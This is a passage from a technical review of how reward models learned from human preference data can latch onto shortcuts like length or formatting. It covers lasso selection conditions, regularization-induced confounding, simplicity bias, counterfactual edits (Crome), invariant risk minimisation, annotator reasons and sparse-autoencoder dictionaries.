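C₁₁ holds the covariances among the true drivers, C₂₁ those between an irrelevant feature and the drivers, and sign(β) shows whether each driver raises or lowers the outcome. To check the condition, one regresses each irrelevant feature on the true drivers, reverses the sign of the coefficient for any driver with a negative effect, and adds the coefficients. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1 for every irrelevant feature. Apart from a technicality about sums that approach 1, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right features as the data grow.

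In the nine-feature example the drivers are independent, so the coefficients are the nine covariances, each 0.27. They add up to about 2.4, so the condition fails by a wide margin.

Giving the cue a weight of v allows the nine drivers' weights to fall by 0.27v each, or 2.4v in total, so the sum of absolute weights falls by 1.4v. Error rises because 36% of the cue's variance is unrelated to quality, which adds 0.18v² to the quantity being minimised. For small v, the penalty falls by more than the error rises. The best choice is v = 1.4λ/0.36, or about 3.9λ, as long as λ is below 0.49. When λ is between 0.49 and 2.4, the lasso selects only the cue.

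At λ = 0.1, the cue has a weight of 0.39 and each driver has a weight of 0.80. At λ = 0.01, the cue's weight is 0.04. More data justify a smaller penalty, so the cue's influence on the score shrinks towards zero, but the cue remains among the selected features at every positive penalty below 2.4. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proved more generally that the lasso's weights can converge to the true ones even when the irrepresentable condition fails. That may be enough for a developer who only wants accurate scores on familiar data, but anyone who reads the selected features as a list of causes would be wrong about the cue with any amount of data.

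Zhao and Yu give a smaller example with two true drivers and a third, irrelevant feature that equals two thirds of each driver plus noise. When both drivers have positive effects, the two coefficients add up to 4/3. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, the lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it. When one driver had a negative effect, the coefficients cancelled and the lasso could find the right pair. A shortcut is therefore most dangerous when it accompanies many good qualities at once, as length plausibly does.

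Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes. With 32 features, 83% of the matrices met the condition when 4 features were true drivers, but only 1.3% did when 16 were. With 256 features, 19.5% met it when there were 32 drivers, and none did when there were 64. Correlations among the features of real responses aren't random draws, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the condition gets harder to meet as the number of drivers grows.

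This is a weakness of the ℓ1 penalty rather than of sparsity in general. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) points out that the condition is assumed because the lasso requires it to succeed, not for any fundamental reason. Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to the lasso shrinking the weights on the true features too much, which the correlated feature then compensates for. They note that searching every subset of features with a standard criterion that penalises model size finds the right set given enough data, when such a search is feasible. A compromise is to run the lasso first and then search only among the features it selects.

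### One driver and a hundred correlates

The same reasoning can favour sparsity. Suppose a single driver, such as whether the final answer is right, determines people's judgments, and a hundred stylistic features each correlate at 0.3 with it but are otherwise independent. Together, the features predict 91% of the driver's variance, so a model could do well using style alone.

A sparse model limited to one feature would pick the driver here, because the driver explains all of the variance and each stylistic feature explains only 9%. The irrepresentable condition also holds, because the sum for each stylistic feature is only 0.3. At λ = 0.1, the lasso gives the driver a weight of 0.9 and everything else zero. An ℓ2 penalty of the same nominal strength gives the driver 0.50 and spreads small weights over the hundred stylistic features, which together contribute nearly as much to the score as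 the driver. If the correlations vanished in new data, R² would be 0.99 for the lasso and 0.73 for the ℓ2 model.

The two examples differ in whether the cause or the shortcut is compact. If there are q independent drivers of equal size, and a cue has correlation ρ with their total, the irrepresentable condition becomes ρ√q < 1. With one driver, any imperfect cue satisfies this condition. With nine drivers the correlation must be below 0.33, and with a hundred it must be below 0.1.

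### Regularization-induced confounding

Statisticians met a form of this problem when estimating treatment effects. Such studies often have many control variables, which represent other possible explanations of the outcome. In *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016) showed that using a penalty to manage these variables can badly distort the estimated treatment effect, a problem they named regularization-induced confounding.

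The model is Y = αZ + Xβ + noise, where Z is the treatment, α is its effect and X contains the controls. The penalty applies only to β. If the controls strongly predict the treatment, overstating the one number α and shrinking the many numbers in β can lower the penalty while fitting the data almost equally well. The resulting bias doesn't depend on the true value of α, so a treatment with no effect can appear to have a large one.

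The nine-feature example fits this model if the cue is the treatment and the drivers are the controls. With an ℓ2 penalty of strength λ on the drivers only, the cue's weight is 2.4λ/(0.36 + λ). At λ = 0.1 the weight is 0.52, although the true effect is zero. A researcher measuring whether jargon sways people could make the same mistake by penalising a long list of content features but not jargon, which would make jargon look more influential than it is.

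In one simulation, Hahn and colleagues set the true effect to 0.1 and the correlation between the treatment and one control to 0.7, and added 49 irrelevant variables. They used a prior that shrinks small weights heavily and large ones very little. With 1,000 observations, estimates made with this prior overstated the effect by 0.048 on average. Their intervals contained the true value in only 35% of the simulated datasets, compared with 96% for ordinary regression, which had almost no bias.

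Their remedy is to predict the treatment, Z, from the controls, subtract the prediction and estimate the effect of the remainder, while still penalising the controls. This reduced the bias to 0.002. In the nine-feature example, the remainder of the cue is unrelated to quality, so its estimated effect would be zero. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) extended the analysis to effects that differ between people and recommended routinely including an estimate of each person's chance of treatment. It found that the bias is worst when confounding is strong and the real effect is modest.

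*Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) considers variables that predict the treatment well but the outcome only slightly. A strong penalty tends to remove them, which can bias the estimate even if the model is otherwise correct. In preference data, a minor quality that nearly always accompanies length could be such a variable.

All of these remedies require the researcher to have already identified the suspect feature and measured the drivers it might stand in for. A sparsity prior is attractive partly because it seems to make this knowledge unnecessary.

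### Hidden causes that touch many features

A sparse model can still succeed when an important cause is unmeasured, if that cause slightly affects many of the measured features. *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) studies an outcome that depends on a few observed features and on hidden variables correlated with them. Suppose some responses come from a stronger language model. People like its reasoning, which no feature measures, and its answers also differ slightly in hundreds of details of vocabulary and rhythm.

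Regression on the observed features then estimates β + b. The vector β holds the true effects and has few nonzero entries, while b holds the influence of hidden variables, which the regression attributes to the observed features correlated with them. The data determine only the sum, so separating β from b requires an assumption. Ćevid and colleagues assume that each hidden variable is correlated with many features, which makes every entry of b small.

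Their method first breaks the feature data into independent directions of variation. A hidden variable that affects hundreds of features together creates a few unusually large directions. The "Trim transform" reduces every direction larger than the median to the median size and leaves the rest alone. A few isolated drivers are unlikely to point along the large directions, so this weakens the hidden influence much more than the true effects. The lasso then runs on the transformed data. For s true drivers, p features and n observations, the total error in the weights is proportional to

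s√(log p / n),

which is the usual rate for the lasso without any hidden causes.

Ćevid and colleagues consider the extreme case of a hidden variable correlated with only one feature. All of its influence falls on that feature's weight, and no transformation of the data can separate it from a real effect, so the influence must be spread over more than one feature. If headings were the only visible sign of the stronger model, the weight on headings would include the whole effect of its reasoning.

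In practice, hidden variables may not have to affect many features for the adjustment to help. *Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (2023) reports simulations with 400 observations, 500 features and five hidden variables. The adjusted method did better than the unadjusted one even when each hidden variable affected only a small proportion of the features, and slightly worse when they affected none.

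The transform would not fix the nine-feature example. It lowers the irrepresentable sum only from 2.4 to 2.0, because the total quality lies along the same large direction as the cue.

Sparsity thus helps when the driver is more compact than the shortcut, and how compact each is depends on the list of features. If the list in the nine-feature example also contained their total as an "overall accuracy" feature, a budget of one would select it, because its R² would be 1, compared with 0.64 for the cue. Which of the two views is right about a given reward model can therefore depend on whether the learned dictionary contains such a feature or only the nine parts.

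### Why networks learn simple features first

So far, the features have been fixed and a penalty has selected among them. A neural network also has to learn its features, and it tends to learn simple ones first. This tendency, called simplicity bias, occurs even without an explicit penalty.

Marty and colleagues explain it as a form of data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its errors, so a rule's total cost is

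L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example caused by its mistakes. With few examples L dominates, and a crude rule is cheapest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a length rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.20 bits per judgment, while a correctness rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.05. The correctness rule has the lower total after 1,000/0.15, or about 6,700, judgments. A third rule might combine correctness with the typical quality of the language model that wrote each response, which it identifies from many small marks. If this rule takes 11,100 bits and wastes nothing, it has the lowest total after 200,000 judgments, but it could fail on responses from a new model. More data therefore helps at first, by overcoming the preference for simplicity that favours the length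 rule, but eventually hurts, because the same preference no longer rules out the more complicated shortcut.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit determined the label, its colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and a watermark was a predictive cue that required memorising many patterns. The networks moved between these features in the order that the theory predicted from description lengths. The researchers controlled how complex and how predictive each feature was, which nobody can do for human preferences.

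Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). They generated data with a core feature that alone could predict 90% of labels and a shortcut that could predict at most 90%, then made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale in the input. When the shortcut was 64 times larger and predicted 85% of labels, deep networks relied on it much more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger.

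A shortcut that is harder to recognise than the intended feature may do no harm. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images made of two stacked pictures. The network had to classify the lower picture as a coat or a dress, and the upper picture was a spurious feature that matched the label perfectly in training. When the upper picture was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than clothing, the trained network still classified 99% of the lower pictures correctly with the upper half blanked out. When the upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, accuracy on the same test fell to 51%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images was above 99% in both cases.

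*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the clearest theoretical result. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method for training neural networks, and XOR is a rule that depends on whether two features differ. For example, the features could be whether a prompt asks for detail and whether the answer is brief, and the answer is good if exactly one of these is true. Neither feature predicts quality by itself, so a network has to combine them. A third feature, such as tidy formatting, agrees with the right label in most examples.

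LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the third feature, the cue, first and exponentially fast. As the network relies more on the cue, it becomes confident about most examples, so those examples contribute less to further learning and the XOR rule remains suppressed. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. The same amount of data would be enough to learn the XOR rule if the cue were absent.

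The full proof applies only when exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare as the number of input features grows. For the case where a fixed share of examples contradicts the cue, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns XOR but doesn't forget the cue. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reported similar experimental results, in which easy spurious features slowed the learning of core features even with unlimited data, and the networks retained the spurious features afterwards. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the reliance on spurious features, so the networks had already learned the core feature but their original last layer had underused it. Real preference data contain many exceptions to any one cue (long answers often lose, for example), so they resemble the case with a fixed share of exceptions more than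 the one in the proof.

### The too-good-to-be-true prior

If shortcuts are usually simple, a developer could treat simplicity as a warning that a solution is a shortcut. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, proposed this as a limit on Occam's razor. They argue that a very simple solution to a hard problem is unlikely to work in every context.

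One way to apply the idea is to first train a small network that can learn only superficial patterns. If it assigns probability p to an example's correct label, that example gets a weight of 1 − p when a larger network is trained. Examples that the small network confidently labels correctly therefore have little influence on the larger one. In tests on pairs of image classes with artificial shortcuts, this weighting improved accuracy when the shortcuts became misleading but slightly reduced it when they remained helpful.

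The small network can also help detect shortcuts. On coloured digits, a large network scored 99.9% and a very simple one only 2.9 points less, which suggested that colour revealed the digit. The large network scored 38% on ordinary digits. A similar check for preferences would compare a full reward model with one given only length and formatting.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, instead treat a strong correlation with the label as a warning sign of a shortcut. They assume that, once a network has separated the features, shortcut features correlate more strongly with the labels than core features do. During training they add random noise to each feature in proportion to its correlation with the label, so the classifier learns to depend less on the most correlated features. This is nearly the reverse of a sparsity prior, which keeps the few strongest features. They report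 the best results to date on standard image benchmarks for shortcuts, using a method that doesn't require the shortcuts to be identified in advance.

Their assumption is right for the nine-feature example, in which the cue's correlation with quality is 0.8 and each driver's is 0.33. It is wrong for the example with one driver and a hundred correlates, where the noise would fall mainly on the driver. The too-good-to-be-true prior has the same difficulty with wanted drivers that are easy to detect. For example, it is trivial to detect whether an answer is in the language of the question, and people have good reason to care about that. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know in advance whether a simple feature will mislead, and the labels in a single dataset aren't enough to determine this.

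### Simple to compute and few in number

Much of the evidence about neural networks concerns features that are simple to compute, whereas a sparsity penalty limits how many features a model uses. A sparse model can still use features that are hard to compute.

| | Few features | Many features |
|---|---|---|
| Simple to compute | Word count | Slightly more formal wording throughout |
| Hard to compute | Whether the result of a long calculation is right | Whether each of an essay's claims is true |

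Dagaev and colleagues tested both simple kinds of shortcut: a line of three coloured pixels in a corner, and a faint pattern of noise over the whole image. Their small network learned both, so a shortcut can occupy every pixel and still be easy to learn. Using the network's predictions to separate images with shortcuts from the others gave 92% accuracy for the line and 90% for the noise, compared with 70% for labelling every image as ordinary.

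In Hermann and colleagues' framework, repetition even makes a feature easier to extract. When they represented two features as coloured shapes, an image classifier relied more on a shape that covered more pixels, even when it was the less predictive of the two. An ℓ1 penalty on individual pixels would not favour the larger shape's colour over the smaller one's if either could be read from a single pixel.

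An ℓ1 penalty on a reward head depends on the size of the weights, not on how hard the features were to compute. If "the calculation is right" and "word count" are both available to the head at the same scale, a unit of weight on either adds the same penalty. The penalty would favour "the calculation is right" if that feature predicted judgments better, although a network trained from scratch might have learned word count first. But if the network never learned to check calculations, that feature won't be available to the head.

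Experiments on simplicity bias therefore don't show that adding a sparsity penalty makes a reward model rely more on shortcuts. The effect depends on whether the model represents its shortcuts in fewer features than the wanted drivers, and researchers have to measure this. An easy shortcut spread over hundreds of features could lose most of its weight under the penalty, while a shortcut that occupies a single feature could gain weight as a wanted driver split across nine features loses it.

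## The case that causal knowledge must come from variation in the data

A sparsity penalty selects the more compact description of the recorded judgments, whether its features cause the judgments or only correlate with them. Supporters of the variation view therefore want researchers to find causes by changing responses and seeing whether people's choices change. They think sparsity can still help researchers choose which features to change.

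### Two causal graphs, one dataset

Suppose every pair in a dataset contains one answer from a stronger language model, which always uses headings, and one from a weaker model, which never does. People choose the answer with headings 70% of the time. Either of these causal graphs could produce the data:

- stronger model → headings → choice
- headings ← stronger model → better reasoning → choice

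Headings cause human preferences in the first graph but only correlate with them in the second. The difference appears only when someone adds headings to the weaker model's answers.

| People who choose the stronger model's answer | Headings drive choices | Reasoning drives choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pairs | 70% | 70% |
| After adding headings to the weaker model's answers | 50% | 70% |

A training method that receives only the recorded pairs must return the same reward model in both cases. Without a penalty, the Bradley-Terry formula gives headings a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A penalty lowers that weight by the same amount whichever graph is true.

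Measuring the quality of the reasoning wouldn't help, because good reasoning occurs in exactly the same answers as headings. A weight of 0.85 on either feature fits the data equally well and has the same ℓ1 penalty. If a researcher recorded reasoning on a scale with twice the spread, a weight of 0.42 would be enough, and the penalty would select reasoning. If the researcher doubled the spread for headings instead, the penalty would select headings, so the choice would depend on the units of measurement and not on what people care about.

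*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. An annotator wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes, and in every comparison the larger box is red and the smaller one is blue. A reward model can fit all the choices by using colour, and then score a small red box higher than a large blue one.

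### When recorded choices reveal causes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take three assumptions from causal inference under which ordinary preference data would be enough:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make if shown that prompt and those responses.
- Unconfoundedness: no unrecorded factor influences both which texts people see and which they would choose.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

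If all three hold, the share of people shown A and B who chose A equals the share of the whole population who would choose A. Assigning prompts and responses to people at random would ensure unconfoundedness, as in a medical trial.

Many datasets break this assumption because users write the prompts and then judge the answers. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that experts and others each make up half the population, and that 80% of experts and 30% of others would choose the answer with more jargon. If experts write 90% of the prompts that produce such answers, 75% of the judgments in the data will favour jargon, compared with 55% in the whole population.

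Positivity is impossible to satisfy for whole texts, because no dataset contains more than a tiny part of what a model could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of latent features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Positivity then requires only that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A good set of units makes this requirement much easier to meet, but some combinations are still rare, such as answers that are both complete and succinct, or informal answers on professional topics.

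They measured how much such correlations harm reward models using UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. They then tested the reward models on new responses with the same correlation and on responses where the correlation was negative.

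| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The two features have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so the problem is realistic. More data could solve it, because the features still vary somewhat separately. In a linear regression with two features, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.7 at 0.63 and 5.3 at 0.9.

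No amount of data helps if it never includes a needed combination. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged responses by helpfulness when the prompt asked for assistance and by harmlessness when it tried to elicit bad behaviour. They used a version with synthetic labels that also judge responses to each kind of prompt by the other standard. When the training data paired each standard only with its usual kind of prompt, all three reward models they tried scored below 55% on the unusual pairings. Accuracy improved when the training data included some unusual pairings, and it improved most in a model with a separate output for each standard and a penalty on internal features that reveal which standard the annotator was using.

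These assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. Data from several environments may permit weaker ones.

### Editing one attribute at a time

Srivastava and colleagues create the missing variation with a method called Crome, which edits responses in bulk:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its answers and names five attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy.
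2. It rewrites rejected answers to improve one attribute and chosen answers to worsen one, with as few other changes as possible. Each improved version receives the label "better than the original", and each worsened version "worse".
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They discard new pairs that a reward model trained on the original data already handles well.
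5. They train a new reward model on the original and remaining pairs, about 3.5 times as many as they started with.

For the ties, training minimises −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when Δ is zero. The unrelated question makes both answers equally useless, so their remaining differences, such as length and formatting, should not affect the score.

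However, the ties only cover irrelevant answers, so a reward model could satisfy all of them and still reward bullet points in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues say that such ties train the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. To come closer to the ideal of changing only spurious attributes, they also had the language model rewrite rejected answers to match the quality of the chosen ones while keeping the rejected answers' style. The rewrites matched that quality imperfectly.

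In Crome, people never judge the edited answers. The labels come from the instruction to improve or worsen an attribute, so Crome trains a reward model to follow attributes that a language model selects as important. This method can't test whether those attributes drive human judgments.

### The work of the edits and of sparsity in the proof

Srivastava and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which every attribute is +1 or −1. The true reward is a sparse polynomial, a weighted sum of a few terms, each a causal attribute or a product of two. The learned reward may also contain spurious attributes and products involving them. Each edit reverses one causal attribute and changes nothing else. Among the weights that reproduce every change in the true reward, the learner picks those with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

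With one causal attribute c and one spurious attribute s, the learned reward is

r = αc + βs + γcs.

Reversing c changes this by 2αc + 2γcs. The term βs cancels because the edit doesn't affect it. If some of the edited answers have s = 1 and others have s = −1, the changes give both α + γ and α − γ, and hence both weights. If every edited answer has s = 1, they give only α + γ. Sparsity then can't reliably separate the two weights, because α = 1 with γ = 0 has the same ℓ1 sum as α = γ = 0.5.

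Sparsity matters more when there are many attributes. Five causal and 100 spurious attributes allow 5,565 terms. The edits cancel the 5,050 terms that contain only spurious attributes, leaving 515. Without sparsity, a learner would need at least 515 edits to determine the weights of the remaining terms. With sparsity, the error bound depends on the number of spurious attributes only through a logarithm.

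The sparsity assumption also determines the cancelled terms. The edits contain no information about β, so minimising the ℓ1 sum sets it to zero. This is correct in this model only because the true reward is assumed to ignore spurious attributes. If people liked formatting for its own sake, the estimate of β would still be zero.

The proof guarantees exact recovery only if the true reward has fewer than k/80 terms, where k is the number of causal attributes. Crome uses five attributes, so the guarantee does not apply. The experiments also use an ordinary neural network trained without an ℓ1 penalty, so their results are evidence for the edits and not for sparsity.

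### What Crome achieved

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones. reWordBench, which the team reconstructed from its description, repeats the test after changes such as paraphrasing, typos and irrelevant code. All three models in the table are versions of Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly.

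| Accuracy | Held-out training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

A developer who tested only on the original source would have ranked Crome last. Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench came mostly from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). A version of Crome that gives each answer a separate Bradley-Terry score also had a higher average than RRM, but scored 3.3 points lower on difficult chat questions.

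Crome also did better than the ordinary reward model at choosing the best of several answers. With 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%, and rated the rest as ties. The tied pairs in the training data contributed to Crome's robustness, since every version trained with them did better than one trained with only the quality edits.

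Part of the gain could come from knowledge that Gemini 2.0 Flash added through its edits. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, named the attributes and wrote the edits, accuracy fell to 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Both figures are still above RRM's, so the method doesn't depend entirely on a strong editor.

### Variation between environments

Researchers can sometimes use variation that already exists. If data come from several environments, such as different websites or groups of annotators, a shortcut may be more reliable in one than in another. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a 2019 method for finding features whose best scoring rule is the same in every environment.

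Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons in one dataset and 90% in another, while a correct answer beats an incorrect one 75% of the time in both. If the datasets are equally large, length predicts 80% of choices overall, so ordinary training gives length more weight than correctness. But the best weight on length is 0.85 in the first dataset and 2.20 in the second, while the best weight on correctness is 1.10 in both.

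The usual version of IRM minimises the sum over environments of

R_e + λ(dR_e/dw)²,

where R_e is the average error in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies every score. The derivative is taken at w = 1. It differs from zero if making all the scores larger or smaller would reduce the error in that environment. With the best overall weight on length, 1.39, the derivative is 0.14 in the first dataset and −0.14 in the second. With correctness it is zero in both, so a large enough λ makes correctness the better choice.

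*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on text classification with three kinds of shortcut in each of three datasets. When the shortcut reversed at test time, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On familiar data it scored 2 to 12 points lower. IRM also worked on a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in biographies, raising average accuracy after a reversal from 43% to 79%.

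These environments were designed to differ in how reliable the shortcut was. When environments are identical, there is no instability to penalize, and IRM behaves like ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work that found little benefit from IRM when the environments were different genres of text. A strong penalty can also remove useful information. In film reviews with inserted actors' names, raising λ from 10 to 100 made the classifier less sensitive to the names but reduced its overall test accuracy from 74.5% to 70.4%.

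For IRM to work on preference data, the effects of shortcuts would have to differ between environments while the effects of the wanted drivers stayed the same. If correct answers won 90% of comparisons among experts and 65% among other people, IRM would penalise correctness too. If people in every environment liked headings to the same extent, IRM would keep headings.

### Sparsity as an aid to the invariance test

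*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) showed that IRM's invariance test fails when a linear model has more features than training examples. The model can then fit every label exactly, even with spurious and random features, so both the error and the invariance penalty are zero. A sparsity constraint can prevent this by limiting the number of features the model uses.

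Zhou and colleagues gave a proof that, when the limit is set to the true number of invariant features, the correct set has the lowest loss given enough examples. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found errors in the proof and corrected them. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, as in the original theorem, but polynomially with the number of invariant features.

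The experiments separate the effects of sparsity and invariance. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to classify coloured digits. Colour strongly predicted the label in the training data, but the correlation was reversed in the test data. The table gives test accuracy for their largest network of this type.

| | No invariance penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No sparsity limit | 22.6% | 60.2% |
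| Sparsity limit | 23.5% | 73.6% |

Sparsity alone added less than one point, but it added 13 points when combined with the invariance test. The combined result was close to the 74.5% achieved by a network trained on digits without the colour cue. Du and Banerjee found the same pattern with paired images, where sparsity changed accuracy from 44.9% to 44.8% without an invariance penalty and from 52.9% to 62.4% with one.

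In the linear model that both papers analyse, the label produces the spurious features, so they remain informative even after a model has all the invariant ones. Du and Banerjee show that neither ordinary nor sparse training can isolate the invariant features in that linear model, even with unlimited data. This result is consistent with the small effect of sparsity alone in the experiments.

The results are only indirect evidence about sparse reward heads. Zhou and colleagues removed connections throughout the network and left its last layer dense. Du and Banerjee did restrict the last layer, but in the paired-image experiment they removed only 12% of its weights. Neither paper used preference data.

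### Asking people for their reasons

An annotator can also supply the missing information by explaining a choice. Hwang and colleagues use such explanations in a method called ReCouPLe. A language model converts the reason, for example "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. The method splits the vector φ that represents each option into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ + remainder.

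Training requires the part along ψ to predict the choice. In one version, a penalty also pushes the two options' remainders to contribute equally to the reward, so that colour can't explain the preference.

Hwang and colleagues tested this version on simulated robots that had to pick up or place the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for one task and blue for the other, and the test swapped the colours. On the picking task, a reward model trained on both tasks without reasons was right 60% of the time. Using the reasons only as an extra prediction target raised this to 62%, while ReCouPLe was right 82% of the time, and 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason.

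A computer program generated both the choices and the reasons, and every reason named the true cause. The experiment therefore shows how useful accurate reasons would be, but it does not test whether the reasons people give are accurate.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two items they prefer, which features mattered, and which item is better on each feature. They assume that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant to that choice, so they swap the values of unmentioned features between the two items and keep the original label. For example, if someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the new pair is (0, 2) and (10, 1), and (0, 2) is labeled as preferred.

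This yields more pairs when the true reward is sparser. One comparison of items with ten features gives up to 2⁸ − 1 = 255 new pairs if two features matter, 31 if five do, and 3 if eight do. The new pairs all repeat one person's statement, so they are not independent judgments. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the full method learned rewards from fewer comparisons than methods that used only part of this information. A user study found no significant increase in effort over ordinary comparisons.

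### Inaccurate reasons

Both methods depend on people knowing why they chose as they did. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain, and *Moral Change or Noise?* found that people who used few features still named relatively many as relevant. For Peng and colleagues' method, naming too many features only reduces the number of swapped pairs. Leaving out a feature that mattered is worse, because some swapped pairs may then have the wrong label.

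A person who unknowingly favours long answers, for example, won't mention length as a reason. The swapped pairs will then train the reward model to ignore length. This misrepresents why the person chose the answer, but it could still improve the reward if length shouldn't count. Leaving out a feature does harm when that feature should count, such as a clear structure that made an answer easier to follow without the reader noticing.

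### Edits that change too much

A language model asked to change one attribute often changes others as well. Srivastava and colleagues cite examples from *RATE* (2024), in which rewriting made texts more formal or removed their HTML tags. *RATE* estimates how much an attribute affects a reward model's score and corrects for such side effects by rewriting each text twice.

Suppose headings add 0.4 to a score and the tidying that accompanies any rewrite adds 0.3. An answer with headings scores 2.0. A rewrite without headings scores 2.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.9, so comparing it with the original gives headings an effect of only 0.1. A second rewrite that restores the headings scores 2.3. Both rewrites include the tidying, so they differ by 0.4, the correct effect.

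The correction works if the side effects are the same in both rewrites. It can't remove changes that belong to the attribute itself, such as the extra words in a fuller explanation. Crome's theorem rules out this case by assuming that changing a causal attribute never alters a spurious one. Yet Srivastava and colleagues use unrelated questions partly because length can change along with clarity. So some of their quality edits also change length, and those pairs could train the reward model to score longer answers higher.

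### Choosing what to edit

Crome never edits spurious attributes directly, so developers need a list of only the causal ones. A language model's list may not match the intended distinction between causal and spurious attributes. Srivastava and colleagues generally class formatting as spurious, but in one of their examples the language model lists "Format" as an attribute of quality, with an importance of 0.15. This was reasonable because the user had asked for a table, but it means the language model decides for each prompt whether an attribute is wanted.

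Omitting a factor from the list causes a different error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that if the factor influences rewards, its omission biases the estimated effects of the others. For instance, if nobody lists consistency between paragraphs, no edit will target it. Edits that improve clarity may also improve consistency, and the researchers would then attribute the combined effect to clarity.

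## Do sparse autoencoders recover real units?

Whether a sparse reward can isolate a driver depends on the features available to it, which often come from an SAE. If one SAE feature mixes correctness with length, any weight on it rewards both. If the SAE splits correctness into dozens of narrower features, rewarding correctness carries a larger sparsity penalty than rewarding a one-feature shortcut, as in the example with nine drivers and one cue.

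An SAE's decoder has a direction for each feature, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when that feature is active. These directions form the dictionary. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the activations have dimensions, so different combinations of features can add up to the same vector.

### When a sparse code is unique

The classical uniqueness condition depends on a dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. No vector has two different codes if each input has at most m active features and the spark is greater than 2m (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*). If two different codes gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which a spark above 2m rules out.

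The condition fails for this small dictionary in three dimensions if responses can have two active features.

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0, 0) |
| Long | (0, 1, 0) |
| Confident | (0, 0, 1) |
| Polite | (0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |

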